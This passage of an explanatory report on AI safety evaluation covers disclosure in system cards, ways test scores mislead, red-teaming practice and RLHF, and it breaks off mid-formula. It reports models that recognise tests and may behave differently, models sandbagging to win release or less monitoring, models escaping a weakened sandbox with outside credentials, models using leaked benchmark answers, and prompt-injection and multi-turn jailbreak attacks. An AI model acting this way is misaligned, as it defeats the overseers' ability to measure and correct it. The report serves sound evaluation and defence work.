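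OpenAI says that further laboratory trials could change its decision to treat Astra as having High biological capability. Until those results are in, treating the model as dangerous is safer than relying on a trial of models more than a year old.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one model with one set of tools, so companies should test again when either changes substantially. For example, if a company gives a chatbot the ability to run code, earlier results may no longer apply. Companies also need to test during training, because a model with strong hacking abilities can do damage inside the company before any customer uses it.

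OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, covers every frontier model it plans to release, as well as agents for internal use that are substantially more capable than earlier ones. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. Other companies also set a timetable. Microsoft checks models for warning signs at least every six months, and the South Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold.

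A timetable is useful because elicitation improves even when the model stays the same. But a company that relied only on a timetable could miss a sudden improvement between tests, so it needs both rules. The EU's code of practice combines them. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests at set trigger points and a full assessment before putting a model on the market. They must repeat the full assessment if they have reason to believe their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

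### What a system card should disclose

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must include the results and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could meet this requirement and still leave readers unable to interpret a score. For each important test, a system card should also give:

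- the step in the scenario that the test stands for, and the threshold it relates to;
- the number of tasks, and how many of them are independent;
- the pass mark, with the reason for it and the date when the company set it;
- the version of the model, its tools, and the number of attempts at each task;
- the score before and after any adjustment for refusals, with a 95% interval;
- any changes since the previous system card, including tests that the company has dropped.

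Companies have good reason to keep some test questions secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let later models learn the answers in training. They can still publish these details without the questions.

The Astra system card includes many of them. OpenAI gives the number of questions, the pass marks and both sets of scores for its High biological tests, and it reports final results for two tests of the Critical threshold that it is retiring. It also publishes a dated list of corrections, including one to its health scores after finding that it had set up the tests incorrectly. But its written account of the biological results gives scores such as 48.44% without an interval. That test has 156 questions, each worth 0.64 percentage points, so two decimal places suggest much more precision than it can provide.

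## Why a test result can mislead

Even a score with a narrow confidence interval can mislead if the test measures the wrong thing, the test is faulty, the grader makes mistakes, or the model recognizes that it is being tested. Adding more questions of the same kind would not fix any of these problems.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its designers want to know. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), Anthropic admits that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

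One common measure is the share of harmful requests a model refuses. A model that refused every question about suicide or self-harm would get a perfect score, but it would also turn away people in crisis without offering support or telling them where to find help. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic counts such a refusal as a failure.

The invented figures below show how the choice of measure can change which model looks safer.

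| Out of 100 in each row | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99 | 96 |
| Harmless requests refused | 35 | 2 |
| People in crisis directed to help | 10 | 94 |

A company that looked only at the first row would choose Model A, but the second row shows that Model A also refuses a third of harmless requests. Model B, however, answers four harmful requests instead of one, and those four might be very dangerous. In its guidance for researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic therefore asks for tests that measure both kinds of failure, report results by severity, and grade each aspect of an answer separately.

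Tests that ask a single question can also mislead because people often get harmful information from a model gradually. A model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from Anthropic in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target.

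Anthropic's remedy is to have a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives even one inappropriate answer, which is stricter than grading each answer separately. If a model has an independent 1% chance of failing at each turn, it will fail about 9.6% of ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A company that lengthened its test conversations could therefore report a worse score for a model that hadn't changed.

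The two kinds of test can also give different results for the same model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model gave harmless answers to single questions slightly less often than Opus 5 did, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. A single overall safety score would not have shown these changes.

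Simulated users may be more direct or more patient than real ones. Anthropic advises researchers to compare simulations with real use where they can, and to test the product they are making claims about. Results from testing a model through its programming interface, for example, may not apply to a consumer chatbot with its own instructions and filters.

### Faulty tests

In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, a model tries to fix real faults in published software, and automated checks then test its solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these had checks that rejected correct solutions.

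That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were especially likely to be faulty. About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty if all the others are sound, which they may not be. Looking at problems that models fail is a good way to find checks that are too strict, but checks that are too lenient would mostly be among the problems that models pass.

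OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Memorizing solutions makes a model look more capable than it is, while checks that reject correct work have the opposite effect. The two errors might partly cancel out in an overall score, but this isn't guaranteed. Passing a problem whose check rejects most correct solutions is a sign of memorization, because the model may have learned the exact answer that the check accepts.

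Models can also find leaked answers during a test. Anthropic corrected one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after improved checks flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The model still solved eight of them, so its score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Because the original answers were correct, Anthropic could detect the leaks only by examining how the model had reached them.

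A company can look for both kinds of fault by having people attempt the problems that every model fails and read a sample of the transcripts in which models succeed. New questions reduce the risk of memorization, at least until they appear in training data.

### Mistakes by automated graders

Human experts cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so companies often use another language model as a judge. Kumari reports that these judges can miss harmful information and give higher scores to longer answers and to models from their own developer. A judge may also mark an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow.

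The way a company presents its rules to the judge can also change its judgment. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues compared judgments of one rule at a time with judgments of a whole set of rules in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026). In one example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without recommending a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the same answer against OpenAI's full Model Spec, which contains the rule.

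Almost all such inconsistencies made the judge more lenient, and they became more common as the set of rules grew. A company could therefore add rules to its policy and find fewer violations of the old ones, even though the model hadn't changed. Clearer rules and further training of the judge helped, but asking it to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. A company could also check every rule separately, but with 100 rules and 10,000 answers, it would need a million judgments instead of 10,000. The stricter judgment isn't always right, so experts still have to decide some cases.

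Automated graders can also flag too many responses that have nothing wrong with them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI products send teachers and students millions of messages a month. Only 0.6% of the graders' flags pointed to real failures, so analysts spent most of their time on false alarms.

This can happen even with a fairly accurate grader if failures are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million messages are harmful, and a grader catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will produce about 10,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of its flags will be correct.

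MagicSchool changed some of the judge models, relaxed the grading rules, and counted a failure only if repeated runs of the judge all agreed. The share of flags that were correct rose to 49%. The 21 graders also flagged every case in an artificial set of the worst failures. That result is weaker evidence about subtle failures, which the unanimity rule is more likely to miss. If a judge flags a subtle failure 70% of the time, three independent runs will all flag it only 34% of the time (0.7³).

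Companies therefore need to compare graders with experts, but overall agreement can be a poor measure. If experts consider 50 out of 1,000 answers harmful, a grader that marks every answer as safe will agree with them 95% of the time but miss all 50 harmful ones. A company should report separately what share of the harmful answers the grader caught and what share of the safe ones it wrongly flagged.

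Experts also disagree with each other, so a model used as a judge shouldn't be expected to agree with them perfectly. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a model can replace human graders. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining people about as well as that person did. Across six models and ten datasets, they found that models could sometimes replace people, depending partly on the instructions. A company should therefore repeat the comparison for each new task and whenever it changes the judge or its instructions.

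### When a model recognizes the test

A grader can accurately report what a model did in a test and still give the wrong impression of what it will do elsewhere. One possible cause is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model may write down its suspicion, or the suspicion may be detectable only in its internal activity.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are two versions of one Anthropic model with different safeguards. When Anthropic released them, it said that they voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that this made their behavior in real use harder to predict.

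cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains the second measure. An investigator uses interpretability tools, which help researchers read a model's internal activity, to review transcripts of automated behavior tests. A judge model then gives each transcript a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. The shares of transcripts that reached this level were:

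| Model | Score of 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures depend on an AI judge and on tools that may miss some of what a model represents internally. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell how to adjust the other results.

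Suppose a model recognizes 40% of tests. If it misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognizes and 5% of the others, the company will measure a rate of 3.4% (0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5%). In real use, where there are no tests to recognize, the rate could be 5%. If the model instead misbehaves in 5% of the tests it recognizes and 1% of the others, the company will measure 2.6%, but the real rate could be 1%.

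Anthropic also ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The newer model may have behaved better, or it may have recognized more often that it was being tested. But Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness figure as Mythos 5.1 and escaped in only 3.3% of scenarios, so awareness alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. This is weak evidence, because the awareness figures come from different tests.

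OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Many people expect the reverse, that models behave better when they know someone is testing them. OpenAI's experiments suggest that what a model thinks a test is for can help explain the difference. For example, a model might treat a warning as part of a puzzle, as in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's models concentrated on solving the task in that evaluation, although OpenAI has not concluded that they recognized the test.

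### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a test of dangerous abilities could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that, according to Anthropic, a person could instruct the model to underperform, or the model could do so on its own, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

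Anthropic had a model check 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for signs of sandbagging or refusal. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that a model hiding its abilities would say so in its visible reasoning. By his account, Anthropic argued that a model might sometimes sandbag silently but would probably mention it at least once. That is reasonable for a careless model, but the absence of any mention would be much weaker evidence if the model were good at concealment.

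A better sign is a result that does not fit the others, such as a strong model scoring below weaker ones only on the dangerous tasks. The company can then train the model further on similar tasks. If the model's score jumps after a few examples, the ability was probably there already. If the score doesn't change, the model may still have the ability, because the training may have failed to bring it out.

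### Why realism is not enough

The obvious way to reduce evaluation awareness is to make tests more like real work. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic computer systems. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes simulations of how models might behave as research assistants inside an AI company.

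Making a test more realistic removes clues that it is a test, such as invented names or tools that give inconsistent replies. However, more capable models detect more clues, and OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Some situations also suggest a test however carefully engineers built the computer system, such as when an assistant suddenly receives an unguarded password and a motive to misuse it.

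A company also can't be sure that its efforts have worked, because a fall in measured awareness may mean that the tests have become more convincing or that the model's suspicion has become harder to detect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". According to Kumari, the company also concedes that models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers think.

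METR (2026) raised the same concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with the company about how well the alignment assessment could detect bad behavior. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results and pointed to minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. Anthropic plans to keep basing part of its case for safety on measures that do not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models in use.

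A company can also directly measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior by running the same scenarios with and without a clue that they are tests. If the model behaves the same way in both versions, awareness is less of a concern. But the comparison will understate the effect if the model already recognized the version without the clue as a test.

### How the errors affect a decision

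Each kind of error can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

| Source of error | Model looks safer | Model looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measure | The test rewards every refusal | The test counts careful medical advice as harmful |
| Faulty test | Checks reject correct solutions to hacking tasks | The answers to hacking tasks have leaked |
| Grader | The judge overlooks instructions that follow a warning | The judge flags harmless answers |
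| Awareness | The model behaves well, or hides an ability, because it recognizes the test | The model treats a real warning as part of a puzzle |

Companies often run several tests and look at the overall pattern, which helps only if the tests have different faults. Suppose each test has a typical error (standard deviation) of σ, and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* tests then has a typical error of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With five tests and a typical error of 10 points each, the average has a typical error of about 4.5 points if the errors are independent, but 7.7 if their correlation is 0.5. Even 100 tests with that correlation would reduce it only to 7.1. Tests that use the same judge, or that the model recognizes as tests in the same way, are likely to have correlated errors.

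*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, and that companies should not rely on them as the main way to ensure safety. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, similarly warns that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results mean much beyond the settings tested.

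An imperfect test can still inform a decision if the company knows the direction of its error. Suppose the pass mark on a hacking test is 60%, and all known faults lower the score. A model that scores 70% has passed, because fixing the faults could only raise its score. A score of 50% is inconclusive unless the company can show that the faults lowered it by less than 10 points.

A test can also be more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often they will misbehave. In OpenAI's study, the tests gave the wrong rate of misbehavior, but models that did better in them also tended to do better in real use. It is risky to assume the direction of such an error. A company that expected models to look better when they knew they were being tested would have corrected the study's results in the wrong direction.

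When a company doesn't know whether a test result is too high or too low, it has to allow for both. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz discusses METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic's threshold was a factor of 2, and the company judged that its use of Mythos 5.2 had not reached that level. METR's estimate concerned a more advanced internal model, but Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic still could not confidently rule out a factor of 2. Anthropic later said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

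In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

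## Red-teaming a model before release

Red-teamers search for whatever makes a model or its safeguards fail, whereas a fixed test puts the same questions to every model. They can use what they learn from each attempt to plan the next. They can find failures that nobody had thought to write a test for, but their results rarely indicate how common those failures are.

### An old term with a wider meaning

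The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for people who modeled the Soviet Union's behavior, while a "blue team" represented the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes how computer security specialists adopted the idea. A security red team thinks like an attacker and maps a system's weaknesses. In penetration testing, a related practice, experts try to break in.

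For AI, the term covers much more. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". The order's examples of flaws included discriminatory answers and unforeseen behavior as well as misuse. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes this definition, and *STAR* (2024) adopts a similarly broad one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

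Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, mainly to look for security flaws. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain that, besides attackers, the team now plays ordinary users, such as a person in distress who turns to a chatbot. They think a harmful answer is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when someone worked hard to get it.

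Security flaws are usually reproducible, and specialists can explain them and judge how serious they are. Harmful answers are harder to assess. Testers may not know why a prompt worked, how often it would work again, or whether other people would agree that the answer was harmful.

### Planning the exercise

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with a harm and working backward to the ways someone could cause it. A team that starts with a list of known tricks may find many failures that would hurt nobody. This approach requires scenarios, but Ziosi and colleagues report that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

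One of Microsoft's examples is an assistant that summarizes email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden instructions for the assistant, which then shows the user a malicious link. An invented plan for testing such an assistant might look like this:

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Harm in view | A scammer's email makes the assistant reveal private messages or show a malicious link |
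| System under test | The finished product with its filters, and the model alone for comparison |
| Participants | Six security specialists, 40 ordinary users who speak eight languages between them, and an automated attacker |
| Access and time | Four weeks; the specialists can see which safeguard blocked each attempt |
| Grading | Severe if any private message leaves the mailbox; two people grade each finding separately |
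| Responsibility | The head of the email product fixes severe findings, and the safety team confirms each fix before release |

The choice of which system to test matters because a product can fail even if its model works well. In a video-processing application, Microsoft's team found an outdated software component that could have given an attacker access to internal resources. Testing the model alone would not have revealed it. But a company that tests only its finished product will not learn how the model behaves for developers who use it without the company's filters.

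The model's abilities also affect the plan. A small model may not understand a request written in code, so testing whether such requests get past its safeguards would probably waste time. The intended use matters too, since a model can do more damage when summarizing patient records than when helping someone write a story.

Testers' access and time vary widely. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Experts had fewer limits and sometimes received versions of the model without safeguards. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release.

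OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The experts who tested GPT-4 typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that this probably influenced how they interpreted risks. For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited a more varied group. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries, had access to successive versions of the model for several months. Some languages may have had only one or two testers, so the number of languages does not show how thoroughly the model was tested in each.

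The company also needs written rules for grading, because people disagree about what counts as a successful attack. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks on Anthropic's models. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure.

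Finally, someone must be required to act on the findings. Microsoft's red team identifies risks, and product teams fix them. Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own testers may have conflicting interests and so never recommend blocking a release, while outside testers may recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. The plan should therefore name someone who can delay the release.

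### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

For Anthropic's exercise, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They talked to an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn, the participants saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. This doubled their chances of finding a failure and produced comparisons that Anthropic could use in training.

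The crowd made 38,961 attacks. Most participants earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. At those rates, all the attacks would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000, excluding staff and reviewers.

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template with a few words changed, which let them finish more tasks and earn more. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's own staff also found types of successful attack that were missing from the crowd's data. Participants without specialist knowledge could not reliably judge whether instructions for making a weapon would work.

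In the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues automated the search at DeepMind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flagged offensive replies. The classifier flagged replies to 18,444 of the 500,000 questions (3.7%).

Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for getting offensive replies. In one version, more than 40% of its questions got such replies, but 78% of them contained the same word, because the model kept exploiting one weakness. A company that counted only offensive replies would have rated this version far higher, although it explored fewer kinds of question.

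The automated attacker also depended on the classifier, which could miss harmful replies or flag harmless ones. Still, the attacker complemented human testers because it was better at finding innocent questions that led to offensive replies. Only 2.3% of the questions in the original set were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of the human-written questions that Perez and colleagues examined.

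| Testers | Cost | Coverage | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | High per hour; companies rarely publish it | Deep, but only in the fields the company recruits from | Similar to skilled attackers; can judge whether dangerous advice would work |
| Crowds | $1.50 to $1.90 per attack for most of Anthropic's participants | Many topics, but people favor harms that are quick to produce | Similar to ordinary users or casual attackers |
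| Automated attackers | Mostly computing; low per attempt | Very many attempts, which may repeat one trick | Similar to persistent attackers; weaker at finding new kinds of harm |

Microsoft combines human testers with automation. By October 2024, its team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, too many to test entirely by hand. It built PyRIT, free software that writes variations of an attack, runs them and scores the answers. The team can also estimate how often an attack works by running it many times.

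The team still relies on people to choose which harms to look for and to recognize new ones. AI graders worked well for simple judgments, such as whether an answer contained hate speech, but were less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so the team brought in specialists. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks written by hand often worked as well as mathematically optimized ones, which usually require full access to the model. A company that tests only sophisticated attacks could miss the simple ones that criminals are most likely to try.

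Human testers also bring knowledge of languages and cultures. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. The result may not hold for languages with much less training data, and a translated test can miss harms specific to a culture. Reading disturbing material all day can also harm the testers, so Bullwinkel and colleagues advise companies to let them step away from the work and provide mental health support.

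### Single messages and whole conversations

Real attackers can rephrase a request after a refusal or build up to it gradually. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), a study by researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, compares attacks made in one message with attacks spread over a conversation. It reports results for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, based on 30,090 single messages and 6,986 conversational attacks.

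Single-message attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model. Conversational attacks succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Single messages that succeeded | Conversational attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
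| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro resisted single-message attacks better than Nova 2 Lite, but Nova 2 Lite did much better in conversations, so single-message results alone could mislead a buyer. All three Amazon models resisted conversational attacks better than single-message attacks, so longer conversations do not always favor the attacker. Turning on Grok's reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before answering, roughly halved the success rate of conversational attacks, so a company should test the settings its customers will use.

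Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that models need more protection. Its results are still useful because Conley and Chang publish their numbers and limitations, and include results that complicate their argument. But they tested models without the filters and instructions that finished products usually have. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that such guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". That is plausible, but the study did not measure how much the guardrails help.

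Cisco also selected the prompts partly because they were likely to succeed, so the percentages do not show how often attacks work in real use. Conley and Chang did not recheck the labels that recorded each success or failure. The two sets contained different attacks, so some of the difference between them may come from what the attackers asked for rather than the length of the conversation.

The conversational results are also less precise than 6,986 independent attacks would make them, because the attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model. GPT-5.4's 24.7%, based on roughly 466 attacks, would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if all the attacks were independent, and about 9 points if the attacks within each conversation always succeeded or failed together. This uncertainty is far too small to explain Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 18% to 73%, but it makes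 the order of the eight models between 8% and 16% uncertain.

Conley and Chang recommend manually reviewing any model whose two success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they do for eight of the 15 models. The rule is useful for finding surprises but would be a poor safety standard, since a model that failed against 80% of the attacks of each kind would pass.

### When testers find nothing

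If a company draws 300 messages at random from ordinary use of its assistant, and the assistant handles them all safely, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The company can therefore use 1% as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. At a 1% rate, a million similar uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

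Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this bound. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Even this bound applies only to messages like those in the sample. Suppose an unusual phrase makes the assistant fail but appears in only 1 of every 10 million ordinary messages. A random sample of 300 has about a 0.003% chance of including it. An attacker who discovers the phrase can use it every time and post it online. If 5,000 people copy it, the assistant could fail 5,000 times, even though the sample accurately represented ordinary use.

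The calculation is also wrong for 300 attempts by a red team, because the testers choose their attacks rather than drawing them at random. If skilled testers fail to break the model, that is more reassuring than 300 ordinary messages without a problem, but how reassuring depends on who the testers were and what they tried. Perez and colleagues make the same point about automated testing, where finding no failures is evidence only about the kinds of input tested.

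A company also cannot expect to remove every weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that if a model has any chance of producing an answer, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They borrow a more realistic goal from cybersecurity, which is to make an attack cost more than it is worth.

The company should therefore record how much effort the testers put in. If specialists spend 400 hours without finding a serious weakness, and discoveries occur at a steady average rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about one discovery every 133 hours. After release, 10,000 people might each spend an hour trying, and if they were equally skilled and worked independently, they could find as many as 75 serious weaknesses. Most would probably be less skilled, but they could also share what they learned, so the estimate mainly shows that the public can quickly exceed a red team's effort.

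### From a finding to a confirmed fix

Suppose a tester makes an email assistant reveal a private message. Engineers first repeat the attack, which works in 30 of 100 attempts. They then write 400 variations in different languages and wordings, use 100 to develop a fix, and keep the other 300 to test it.

The company can use the 300 variations as a repeatable test for every later version. It can pair the other 100 with safe responses and use them as training data, much as Anthropic used its crowd's choices to train models with human feedback. It could also change the product to require the user's approval before anything leaves the mailbox. That might stop undiscovered attacks, if users read what they approve.

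Some findings require only a product change. Microsoft's video-processing team replaced the outdated component and ran it in an isolated environment without network access. Training the model would not have fixed the flaw. For their offensive chatbot, Perez and colleagues suggested removing some examples from the training data, changing the chatbot's instructions and blocking certain phrases.

After the fix, the engineers run the 300 variations they kept. If none works, similar attacks probably succeed less than 1% of the time, although this estimate is less reliable if many variations share the same wording. If the fix only reduces the attack's success rate from 30% to 3%, someone who can make 100 independent attempts still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), so the company might also have to limit repeated attempts.

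The engineers should also check that the assistant still summarizes harmless emails, since it could pass the attack test by refusing to read anything unusual. The original testers then try to get around the fix. Microsoft used several rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks.

### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and studied six red-teaming exercises, covering Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two Anthropic models, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. They found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, who should do it, what counts as success or what should happen afterward. For example, one exercise might look for threats to national security, and another for any harmful answer.

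All six exercises found harmful or risky behavior, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Specific examples were published for only three, and it was often unclear whether the developer had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting such a loosely defined activity as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

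This criticism has limits, because the researchers relied on public information and could not see everything the companies did. Releasing a model after fixing its problems can also be a reasonable decision. And in every exercise, red-teaming found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so Feffer and colleagues want companies to keep using it alongside other evaluations. Their objection is strongest when a company expects the announcement that it red-teamed a model to count, by itself, as evidence of safety.

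They recommend that every report cover at least four things:

- the time, money, computing power and expertise the exercise used;
- whether it succeeded by criteria set in advance;
- what the developer did to reduce the risks it found;
- any other evaluations of the same system.

OpenAI's transparency report gives the number of outside testers for GPT-4o, their languages and countries, and their approximate period of access. Its summary does not give the hours they worked, the cost, or how many weaknesses they found and OpenAI fixed. For details, it refers readers to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which also credits testers by name.

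Companies have good reason to withhold working attacks, but they can publish most of this information without them. For the invented email assistant, a useful report could state that six specialists spent 400 hours on the finished product and found 14 weaknesses, three of them severe. It could add that the company fixed all but two minor ones, that the testers could not get around the fixes in another 80 hours, and that nobody tested emails containing images. A hospital that receives scanned letters by email would then know to ask for that test before using the assistant.

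## Training a model with human feedback to reduce risk

When red-teamers find harmful answers, a company can train the model on human preferences (RLHF) to give such answers less often. This training does not remove the knowledge behind the answers, and it can teach the model to please people instead of helping them.

### From example answers to a trained model

RLHF starts with a model that has learned only to predict text. If a user asks it "Can I take my sleeping pills with wine?", it might continue with another question, because lists of questions are common online. The company first trains the model on examples of good answers, so that it learns to respond like an assistant.

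The model then writes two or more answers to each of many thousands of prompts, and human raters choose the best one. One answer to the question about sleeping pills might explain that the combination can slow breathing dangerously, while another might say that a small glass is fine. Raters usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

Next, the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces a number, called the reward. Developers usually relate rewards to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank things from paired comparisons:

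P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Here *x* is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, *r*(*x*, A) and *r*(*x*, B) are their rewards, and *e* is about 2.718. If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts that raters will choose each answer half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that raters will choose the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

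Only the gap between two answers' rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. No particular reward means that an answer is safe. The gap depends on how consistently people prefer one answer, not on how much harm the other could do. If 95% of raters reject a rude answer and the same share reject advice to take a fatal dose, the gap is about 2.9 in both cases. A company that wants training to treat the fatal advice as worse has to supply that information separately, for example by asking raters to grade severity.

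In the last step, the model answers more prompts, and reinforcement learning makes answers with high rewards more likely. A penalty limits how far the model can move from its starting point. The training tries to find the model π that maximizes:

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

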